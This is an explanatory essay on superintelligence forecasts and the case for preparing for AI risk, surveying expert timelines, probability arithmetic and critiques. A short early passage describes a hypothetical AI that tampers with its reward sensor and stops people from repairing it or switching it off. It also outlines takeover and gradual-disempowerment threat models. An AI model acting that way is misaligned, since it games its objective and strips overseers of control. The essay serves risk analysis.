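# Why AI risk becomes more urgent if superintelligence may arrive within decades

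## What is the argument, and what does it depend on?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. It does not exist, and nobody knows when it will. Some philosophers, AI researchers and grant-makers still think governments, companies and charities should put serious effort into preparing for it now. Their argument depends only on a real chance that superintelligence arrives within decades, a real chance that it leads to catastrophe, and the ordinary principle that people should not neglect dangers of that size.

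This argument is about priorities. Someone who expects superintelligence to come late, or to go well, can consistently accept the argument, just as a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire can buy insurance. How much effort to put into reducing the risk is a separate and harder question.

### Terms

Forecasters use several terms for advanced AI, and a probability given for one does not apply to the others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours uses the term for systems that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), suggests that there is no exact moment when AI becomes AGI or when AGI becomes superintelligence,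 but that the distinction is still useful for planning.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't establish when superintelligence will, because the gap between them could be less than a year or more than a decade. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from handling nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to clearly outdoing the greatest human minds in nine out of ten fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four years, and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten.

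Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving), wanted a term that did not depend on AI resembling the human mind. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do most people's jobs at a similar cost would probably qualify, and AI that only sped up research in a few important sciences might too. Superintelligence would almost certainly qualify, but AI could also qualify without being superintelligent, so anyone's probability for transformative AI by a given year should be at least as high as their probability for superintelligence by that year.

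In this literature, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive, rather than a single predicted year.

### How superintelligence might be catastrophic

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control to AI. People could lose control by building a very capable system that pursues a goal they did not intend. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, summarises the worry that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them for any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity. Karnofsky gives a more concrete case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers train some systems to maximise a numerical reward. A capable enough system could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then stop anyone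 from repairing the sensor or switching the system off, and this would be a correct solution by the formal standard of its training. Even if AI does what it is told, a government or a terrorist group could misuse it to develop weapons or to seize power that nobody can take back. Control could also be lost through gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more of their work, decisions and institutions to AI, through steps that each look reasonable, until they can no longer direct what happens.

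### The premises

The barest version of the argument is recent. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers what he calls an "ultra-minimal" case for worrying. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and there is no reason to assume that politics or society will. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years.
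2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, the gradual disempowerment of humanity is a credible concern.
4. Society should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to count as one.

From these he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures.

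Chappell's argument assumes very little. It requires only a 1% chance that superintelligence will arrive in the next five years. Other versions assume more. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, that this could transform society, that the transformation could be extremely fast, that it would bring existential risks, and that work on those risks is useful and neglected. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes even stronger assumptions. It holds that, without breakthroughs in controlling what AI systems value, systems that can reason about the hard sciences as well as humans will, as a strong default, want to kill everyone if they can. A reader who finds that claim wildly overconfident can still accept Chappell's argument.

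Chappell's modest premises support only a modest conclusion. He leaves open what form the response should take, and writes that he is addressing people who claim that AI safety is not worth discussing at all. If his argument works, it justifies some effort, but not a particular budget, a ban, or ranking AI above pandemics.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "can't be confident", which doesn't specify a probability. Someone who thinks humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving superintelligence and someone who thinks the chance is 50% might both say they can't be confident, though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 500. Karnofsky recognized this problem ten years earlier, in his 2016 background essay. He warned that failing to prove a probability is very low is not an argument that it is reasonably high, and he rejected appeals that rest only on the brain's inability to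 tell small probabilities apart.

Chappell's earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, offers a partial answer. One can estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from humanity's record of survival, from what specialists believe, or from the merits of the arguments themselves. Someone unsure which method to trust should give each some weight, and since some methods yield high figures, the weighted average will not be tiny. If a method that puts the risk at 10% gets a tenth of the weight, and every other method puts the risk at zero, the result is still 1%. This is a better argument than the appeal to lack of confidence because it produces a number. But that number is only as reliable as the weights, and Chappell admits that his own figures (0.1% to 5% for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century) are "basically made-up".

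### Three quantities

People often talk about "the risk from AI" as if it were one number. At least three go into any decision about preparing:

- the probability that superintelligence arrives by a given date (P);
- the conditional risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence (R);
- the share of that conditional risk that preparation would remove (D).

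Preparation then reduces the probability of catastrophe by P × R × D. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 20% over the next twenty years, R is 5%, and a programme of research and regulation would remove a tenth of the conditional risk, so D is 10%. The chance of catastrophe from superintelligence built in that period is 20% × 5%, or 1%. The programme lowers it to 0.9%, a reduction of one in a thousand. If P is instead Chappell's minimum of 1%, with R and D unchanged, the reduction is one in 20,000. If D is zero, preparation doesn't reduce the risk, however high P and R are.

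Keeping the factors separate matters because people who agree on the overall risk can respond differently to the same news. Suppose one person is certain that superintelligence will arrive within twenty years and thinks it has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another thinks it has a 2% chance of arriving in that time and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Both put the overall risk at 1%. News that AI progress had sped up would not change the first person's estimate, but it could multiply the second person's several times.

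Simply multiplying the three factors leaves out two complications. First, the factors depend on one another. An early arrival leaves less time to make the technology safe, which probably raises R, and less time for slow preparations to work, which lowers D. A careful calculation would therefore multiply the three factors for each possible year of arrival and add up the results. Second, D can be negative. Karnofsky thought people trying to do good could easily do harm, for instance by stirring up alarm that leads to premature or counterproductive regulation.

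### Importance and urgency

Urgency is how much people lose by waiting, which is different from importance, or how much is at stake. An asteroid due to strike the Earth in three hundred years would be extremely important, but if deflecting it took twenty years of work, people would lose almost nothing by waiting until next decade to start.

The argument depends on lead time, the years between starting a preparation and having it ready to use. Suppose a preparation takes ten years. If people start it in 2026, it will be ready in 2036, and if they start in 2036, it will be ready in 2046. The delay does damage only if superintelligence arrives between 2036 and 2046. If it arrives earlier, both starts are too late. If it arrives later, both are in time, and the later start may even be better because the people doing the work will know more about the technology. So the urgency of this preparation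 depends much more on how likely superintelligence is to arrive in those ten years than on whether it ever arrives.

In the minimal argument, Chappell's 1% chance of superintelligence within five years makes the danger near-term. But if superintelligence did come that soon, only quick measures would help, such as tighter security at AI companies or emergency plans. The case for slow work, like building up a research field or negotiating a treaty, has to rest on the chance that superintelligence arrives later.

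Karnofsky chose a twenty-year window because philanthropy often takes a long time to have an effect, through the growth of organisations and fields. He argued that something twenty years away is therefore already urgent for a funder. He also said that if he thought the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was negligible, he would still fund work on AI risk because of the stakes, but would rank it lower.

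### What opponents deny

Chappell finds it hard to tell what other philosophers disagree with when they confidently dismiss AI risk. They may think the probability of an AI catastrophe is negligible, meaning too small to affect a careful decision-maker's choice. Or they may accept that it is non-negligible but think it is acceptable to ignore. The distinction is useful because evidence about AI progress can persuade only those who object to the probability.

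Commenters on the essay raised several objections to the probability. One, an AI researcher who writes as fergusq, started by assuming that superintelligence has far less than a 1% chance of appearing in any given decade, and saw nothing in current systems to raise that estimate. Fergusq argued that language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. Fergusq also considered early progress a poor guide, since Charles Babbage's design for the Analytical Engine excited its readers in the 1840s, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell replied that a decade with startling progress, in which a fair number of experts take superintelligence seriously, deserves more than an average share of the probability. He added that Babbage's contemporaries could have given rapid progress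 a small but real chance while still thinking it 99% likely that they would soon hit an obstacle.

Another commenter, David Mathers, assumed a 25% chance of AGI within a century. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade, and cutting the coming decade's share by a factor of five leaves 0.5%. This is below Chappell's threshold, and it is for AGI, an easier target than superintelligence. Mathers still thought it worth worrying about, though he conceded that 25% might be far too high. The estimate depends heavily on that starting assumption, and waiting would not easily settle who is right. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in the same discussion that if ten years pass without AGI, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it a 0.002% chance can both say they were right.

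Vasco Grilo put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. Chappell's 1% is the probability that superintelligence arrives in that period. Someone could hold both estimates, but only by believing that superintelligence built within the decade would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone before the decade ended. That belief is extremely optimistic and needs its own defence. Grilo favoured some investigation and precaution but denied that more was urgent.

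In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell argues against ignoring non-negligible risks, using the example of a nuclear reactor near his home. He would expect it to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing catastrophically during his lifetime, but he would still want it to have safety engineers. That seems reasonable, but reactor engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail and have tested ways of preventing it. The comparison supports acting on small probabilities when the protection works, but it doesn't show that we have such protection against AI risk.

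Chappell's question leaves out one way to resist the conclusion. Fergusq insisted that even a 1% chance within a decade would not make AI safety a good use of effort, because companies, universities and some governments already work on it, and because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist. This is an objection to D. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment, and his argument has no premise that precautions would help. His call for "further investigation" partly addresses this, since investigation could show whether they would, but a critic who thinks the research is impossible will not want to fund that either. 80,000 Hours includes usefulness and neglect as an explicit premise, and estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important problems. That could be true even if the problems get plenty of public attention.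 Whether a few thousand is too few depends on the size of the risk and on what another thousand could achieve.

### From 2016 to now

In 2016, the part of the argument that needed defending was the probability of early arrival. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky argued at length for a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036. He estimated the probability at 10% or more, which he called a moderately robust judgement, and was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would yield at least 1%. Surveys of experts supported this view, but he distrusted them because most respondents seemed to answer without much thought. He relied more on a year of conversations with technical advisers, among them Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. They had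 listed the main unsolved problems in AI and found none that clearly required many major breakthroughs. Karnofsky acknowledged that these advisers were his friends and not a representative sample, and that readers could not check the conversations.

On that basis he made AI risk a major priority for the Open Philanthropy Project, committing senior staff time more than money at first. His case rested on three tests: importance, neglect by others, and tractability, meaning whether extra work would achieve anything. Tractability had long been his main reservation, because he thought AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant to it. The twenty-year probability weakened that worry, since methods would have less time to change if the technology came soon. Conversations with researchers also persuaded him that some of the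 problems were worth studying whenever it arrived.

In her newsletter *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls an earlier disagreement over AI timelines. People with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once, because safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies could take just as long. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced in the next 30 years or so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Each side's priorities followed from when it expected advanced AI, and Toner considers the disagreement perfectly sensible.

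Ord recounts in the Forethought essay that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, as the alarmed side used to, while some of those with short timelines speak of five years or less. Anyone who now expects it in 10 or 20 years can no longer justify doing nothing by saying it is too far off, because the preparations take about that long. They can still argue that the conditional risk is low or that present-day work will not reduce it. Not everyone has shortened their timelines, though. A reader responding to Toner's post described a room full of computational physicists who laughed in early 2025 when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them, and one answered "not in our lifetimes".

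## How likely is superintelligence within the next few decades?

Several groups have asked experts and practised forecasters for probabilities, but nearly all asked about AGI rather than superintelligence. Estimating the likelihood of superintelligence therefore means first forecasting when AGI will arrive, then judging whether AI would go much further and how long that would take.

### How to read a forecast

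The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how both groups answered questions about AGI in April and May 2026.

The institute set a high bar for AGI. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. Such a system would be far better than an average worker, but it would not have to be superintelligent.

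The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If this happens at all, the median year experts expected was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. Multiplying the two answers gives overall probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. This calculation is rough, and the institute does not make it.

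Multiplying medians like this isn't strictly valid, because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance that AGI comes this century and, if it does, the chance that it comes by 2050. The first answers 100% and 20%, the second 80% and 50%, and the third 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for AGI by 2050 are 20%, 40% and 18%, so the true median is 20%. With different answers, it could just as easily be above 40%. The 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of the panel's view, good enough to rule out 4% but not 30%.

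The wording of the question also matters, because panellists were predicting what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as what will exist. The institute revised its report on an earlier wave, along with the post *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected to how it had presented the answers to this kind of question. The requirement that the system be commercially available could also make the predicted dates later, because a system that nobody can buy would not count as AGI for the panel, however capable it was. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems for internal use.

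### Two questions, fifty-six years apart

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

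The survey also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098. This is very odd because jobs consist of tasks, so the date for automating every job should be close to the date for automating every task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs that machines could technically do, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, because earlier summaries showed only the answers about tasks. Quoting 2042 without 2098 makes researchers look much more confident of early arrival than they are.

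The early part of the forecast distribution depends less on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers made forecasts assuming that science continues undisrupted. They put the 50% date at 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations, a gap of 69 years. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart. These dates matter more to the argument for preparing, which requires only a real chance of arrival within decades, and both are early.

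The sample also has problems. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses for the latest survey, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. 80,000 Hours also doubts that people who are good at AI research are necessarily good at forecasting the whole field.

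### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much earlier dates. It is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. It also forecasts superintelligence directly, which few others do.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese commentary on the new model, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. By April 2026, the forecasters were moving their dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's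 own median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of programming task AI systems could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, faster than he and Lifland had thought.

The largest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August,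 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

That conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows the same reversal, with forecasters moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. When well-informed people revise their dates by years within a few months, any particular date they give is too unstable to plan around. But the revisions matter much less to whether superintelligence will arrive within thirty years, because even at its most cautious, the group's representative date was 2034.

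Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. Ord cites this in the Forethought essay and points out that the site's combined forecast still covers a very wide range of dates.

### The case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks it's a mistake to pick a side between short and long timelines. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 10% chance that it arrives sooner and about a 10% chance that it takes longer. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

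Ord spreads the probability so widely for two reasons. First, intelligent, well-informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that the others have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly. Second, the experts themselves are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Although the two men were known for opposite views, each gave a lot of probability to years that the other thought likely.

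Counting the views of people who think the whole subject is silly changes the estimate less than one might expect. These sceptics rarely publish probability distributions, and most of the people Ord discusses study or build AI for a living, so one can object to the choice of whose views count. But suppose a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of superintelligence within some period decides there is a one-in-five chance that the sceptics are right and the true figure is zero. The estimate falls to 16%. To get it below 1%, the forecaster would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right.

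### From AGI to superintelligence

AI could reach the level of good professionals and then stall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether this will happen, and examines routes beyond human level and the frictions that could slow or stop progress. A forecast for superintelligence therefore has to include both the chance that AI gets past human level and the time this would take.

The rough calculation above gives about a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts and assuming that the probability rises steadily between 2039 and 2050. Scott Alexander estimates a 75% chance that the gap between AGI and superintelligence lasts less than ten years. Multiplying the two gives at least about a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2056, since this leaves out any cases in which AGI arrives after 2046. This is only an illustration, because Alexander's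 starting point isn't quite the institute's milestone and his figures are one blogger's guess.

The gap would be short if AI could improve itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and those could design better ones still. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and its possible result is an "intelligence explosion". Whether that happens depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder.

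Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If each generation takes the same amount of work, the second will take 8 months and the third a little over 5. The whole series will take less than 36 months, however many generations follow. But if each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, each will take 12 months and progress won't accelerate. If each takes twice as much work, the second will take 16 months and the third about 21, so progress will slow down even though AI is doing more of the research.

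METR's estimate is the most direct evidence for rapid self-improvement in 2026, because it concerns a real company's progress rather than a laboratory demonstration. But a speed-up of 1.7 times, measured once, fits all three of those cases. Several measurements over time would be more informative. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, began to extrapolate a similar measure, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. They estimate how long the amount above 1 takes to double, so programmers working 1.5 times as fast count as 0.5. They prefer this to projecting the length of tasks AI can complete, because nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to manage before a company could do without programmers. The method still assumes that the doubling continues.

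Programs that modify themselves already exist. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. The paper notes that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Self-improvement could also run into physical limits. According to 一色, the AI Futures Project's December model accounted for shortages of electricity and chips and for delays in building data centres, which helped push back its predicted dates.

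Researchers disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave it about a 50% chance once machines can do every task, according to 80,000 Hours. In interviews with 25 researchers, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. The company staff may know more about what their systems can do, or they may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and the interviews don't show which.

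Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, it could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if it did not speed up its own development. If so, slow self-improvement would delay superintelligence, but probably not by many decades. If transformative AI arrived within two years, Ord would bet that reckless self-improvement at an AI company was the cause. A later arrival would leave time for it to happen in other ways.

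Few surveys ask about superintelligence itself, but the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about it in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. The poll shows that some researchers expect superintelligence within a decade, but it was small and conducted online, so it can't establish how common that belief is.

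### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

Some prominent researchers think present methods won't be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, recent progress in language models is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone has to find a different approach first, and it is hard to predict when that will happen.

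In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while only 19.4% said that current methods were sufficient. Yet 66% of the same respondents said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but it is consistent to believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is only a few years away, given how many people and how much money are now devoted to finding one.

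HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, citing the Guardian, reports a different doubt from Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI performance was, and that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. That inertia is a good reason to expect transformative AI later, since the term refers to AI's effect on the world, but a weaker reason to expect superintelligence later, because a company could build a superintelligent system while most offices were still learning to use earlier AI.

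Heads of AI companies have an incentive to predict early arrival, because it helps them raise money and recruit staff. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more guarded, saying that his company might totally fail to meet its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It seems reasonable to give such statements little weight, but there is a case for early arrival without them. The AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, and its respondents still gave 2042.

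Academics, by contrast, have reasons to understate how likely superintelligence is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes the "AI winters", when AI researchers had a bad reputation because they had promised too much. Afterwards, academics avoided speculation and concentrated on rigorous results. This habit is good for research, but it can make people reluctant to say that something dramatic is likely even when they have evidence for it.

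### Multiplying the steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, makes the most detailed argument for a very low probability. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both writers thought AGI was likely in the long run and could threaten humanity's existence, so they were arguing only about the date. The contest's judges had given probabilities of roughly 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043.

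They argue that transformative AGI needs many things to go right, and that none of them is guaranteed. They estimated the probability of ten steps, each on the assumption that the previous ones had happened, and multiplied them. The first column below gives their estimates. The other two are calculations added here to test how sensitive the result is, with every estimate moved a quarter of the way towards 100% in one and half of the way in the other.

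| Step, by 2043 | Their estimate | A quarter of the way to 100% | Half of the way to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in quantity | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 60% | 73% |
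| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.9%** | **12%** |

The result is very sensitive to the estimate for each step. No estimate in the last column looks absurd, yet their product is about thirty times the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached. Small errors in the same direction multiply, so someone who is a little too pessimistic about each step will be far too pessimistic about the whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and invited readers to substitute their own figures, though they thought it would be hard to get above 10%.

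A separate problem is that the steps may be correlated. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. Now suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and each step has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. The average for each step is still 60%, but the chance that all ten succeed is now about 17%, because success at one step is evidence that the others will be easy too.

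A forecaster can deal with this by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, the right figures would be 60% for the first step, 75% for the second and 84% for the third, with later steps rising towards 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated their steps this way. They assumed, for instance, that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories much faster than the present one. They also thought some dangers would be worse in such a world, since a country might go to war if it saw a rival about to build AGI. So they did consider correlation, but it is hard to check whether they adjusted their figures enough, because few people have good intuitions about how likely a seventh step is once the first six have succeeded.

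"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the probability at 0.4%, in large part because it requires AGI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. Superintelligence might be an existential danger without meeting any of those conditions. The paper itself acknowledges that cost is irrelevant to catastrophes in which an AI does something exceptional once, such as designing a weapon. Removing the steps for cost, robots and mass production of chips, while keeping the paper's other estimates, raises the combined probability from 0.4% to 9%. That is probably too high, because even one superintelligent system might need an enormous amount of computing, and superintelligence might need better algorithms than AGI does. Still, a person could accept most of the paper's reasoning and think that dangerous AI by 2043 is far more likely than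 1%.

Since 2023, most of the news has been about software. AI systems have become widely used programming tools, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' expectations. In spring 2026, the institute's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported a system that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

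This should raise the first two estimates in the table, but it can't overturn the argument alone, because the product would still be only 1.7% if both software steps were certain. The 16% estimate for cost lowers the product more than they do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their best guide to how much computing AGI needs. They estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve no more than a hundredfold within 15 years, so AGI could be cheap enough only if it needed much less computing than the brain. Customers already pay for AI that does some skilled programming, which suggests that at least some professional work doesn't need as much computing as the brain, but this is far from showing that all work can be done so cheaply.

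### Who puts it below 1%?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but they expected substantially higher probabilities after that. A war that delayed AGI from 2042 to 2046 would count as a failure in their calculation but make little difference to someone asking about the next three decades.

None of the surveys or forecasting groups gives a figure that low for AGI either. The rough multiplication above implies that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance between 40% and 60% by 2056. Even on the question about occupations, which produced the latest dates, researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance by 2037. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9% said nobody can ever build AGI.

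The evidence on superintelligence is thinner, and a low estimate is easier to defend. Someone who accepts the institute's dates for AGI could still put the probability of superintelligence by 2056 below 1%, but only if they think AGI has less than about a 1 in 50 chance of leading to it by then. The other way to get below 1% is to start from a very low estimate, as fergusq did. That estimate was far less than 1% per decade, which comes to less than 3% over thirty years and possibly less than 1%. But fergusq did not forecast how long AI systems will take to acquire the abilities they now lack.

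## If it arrives, how likely is a catastrophe, and can such estimates guide policy?

Most surveys of AI risk ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by a certain date, or ever, rather than how likely a catastrophe is if superintelligence arrives. The answers therefore include people's doubts about whether it will arrive at all. If someone gives a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 60% chance of superintelligence by then, their estimates imply a risk of about 5% if superintelligence arrives, assuming that less capable AI couldn't cause extinction.

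### What researchers and forecasters expect

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some of them gave very large figures.

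The same paper describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer to an adapted version of the question was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, so it was not a random sample, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists spent several months estimating the chances of various disasters and trying to change one another's minds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, though they don't trust its numbers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median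 superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, which even a nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause. A world in which billions of people lived permanently under the control of AI would not count, although it would be an existential catastrophe. The tournament's figures therefore leave out part of the risk that AI Impacts asked about.

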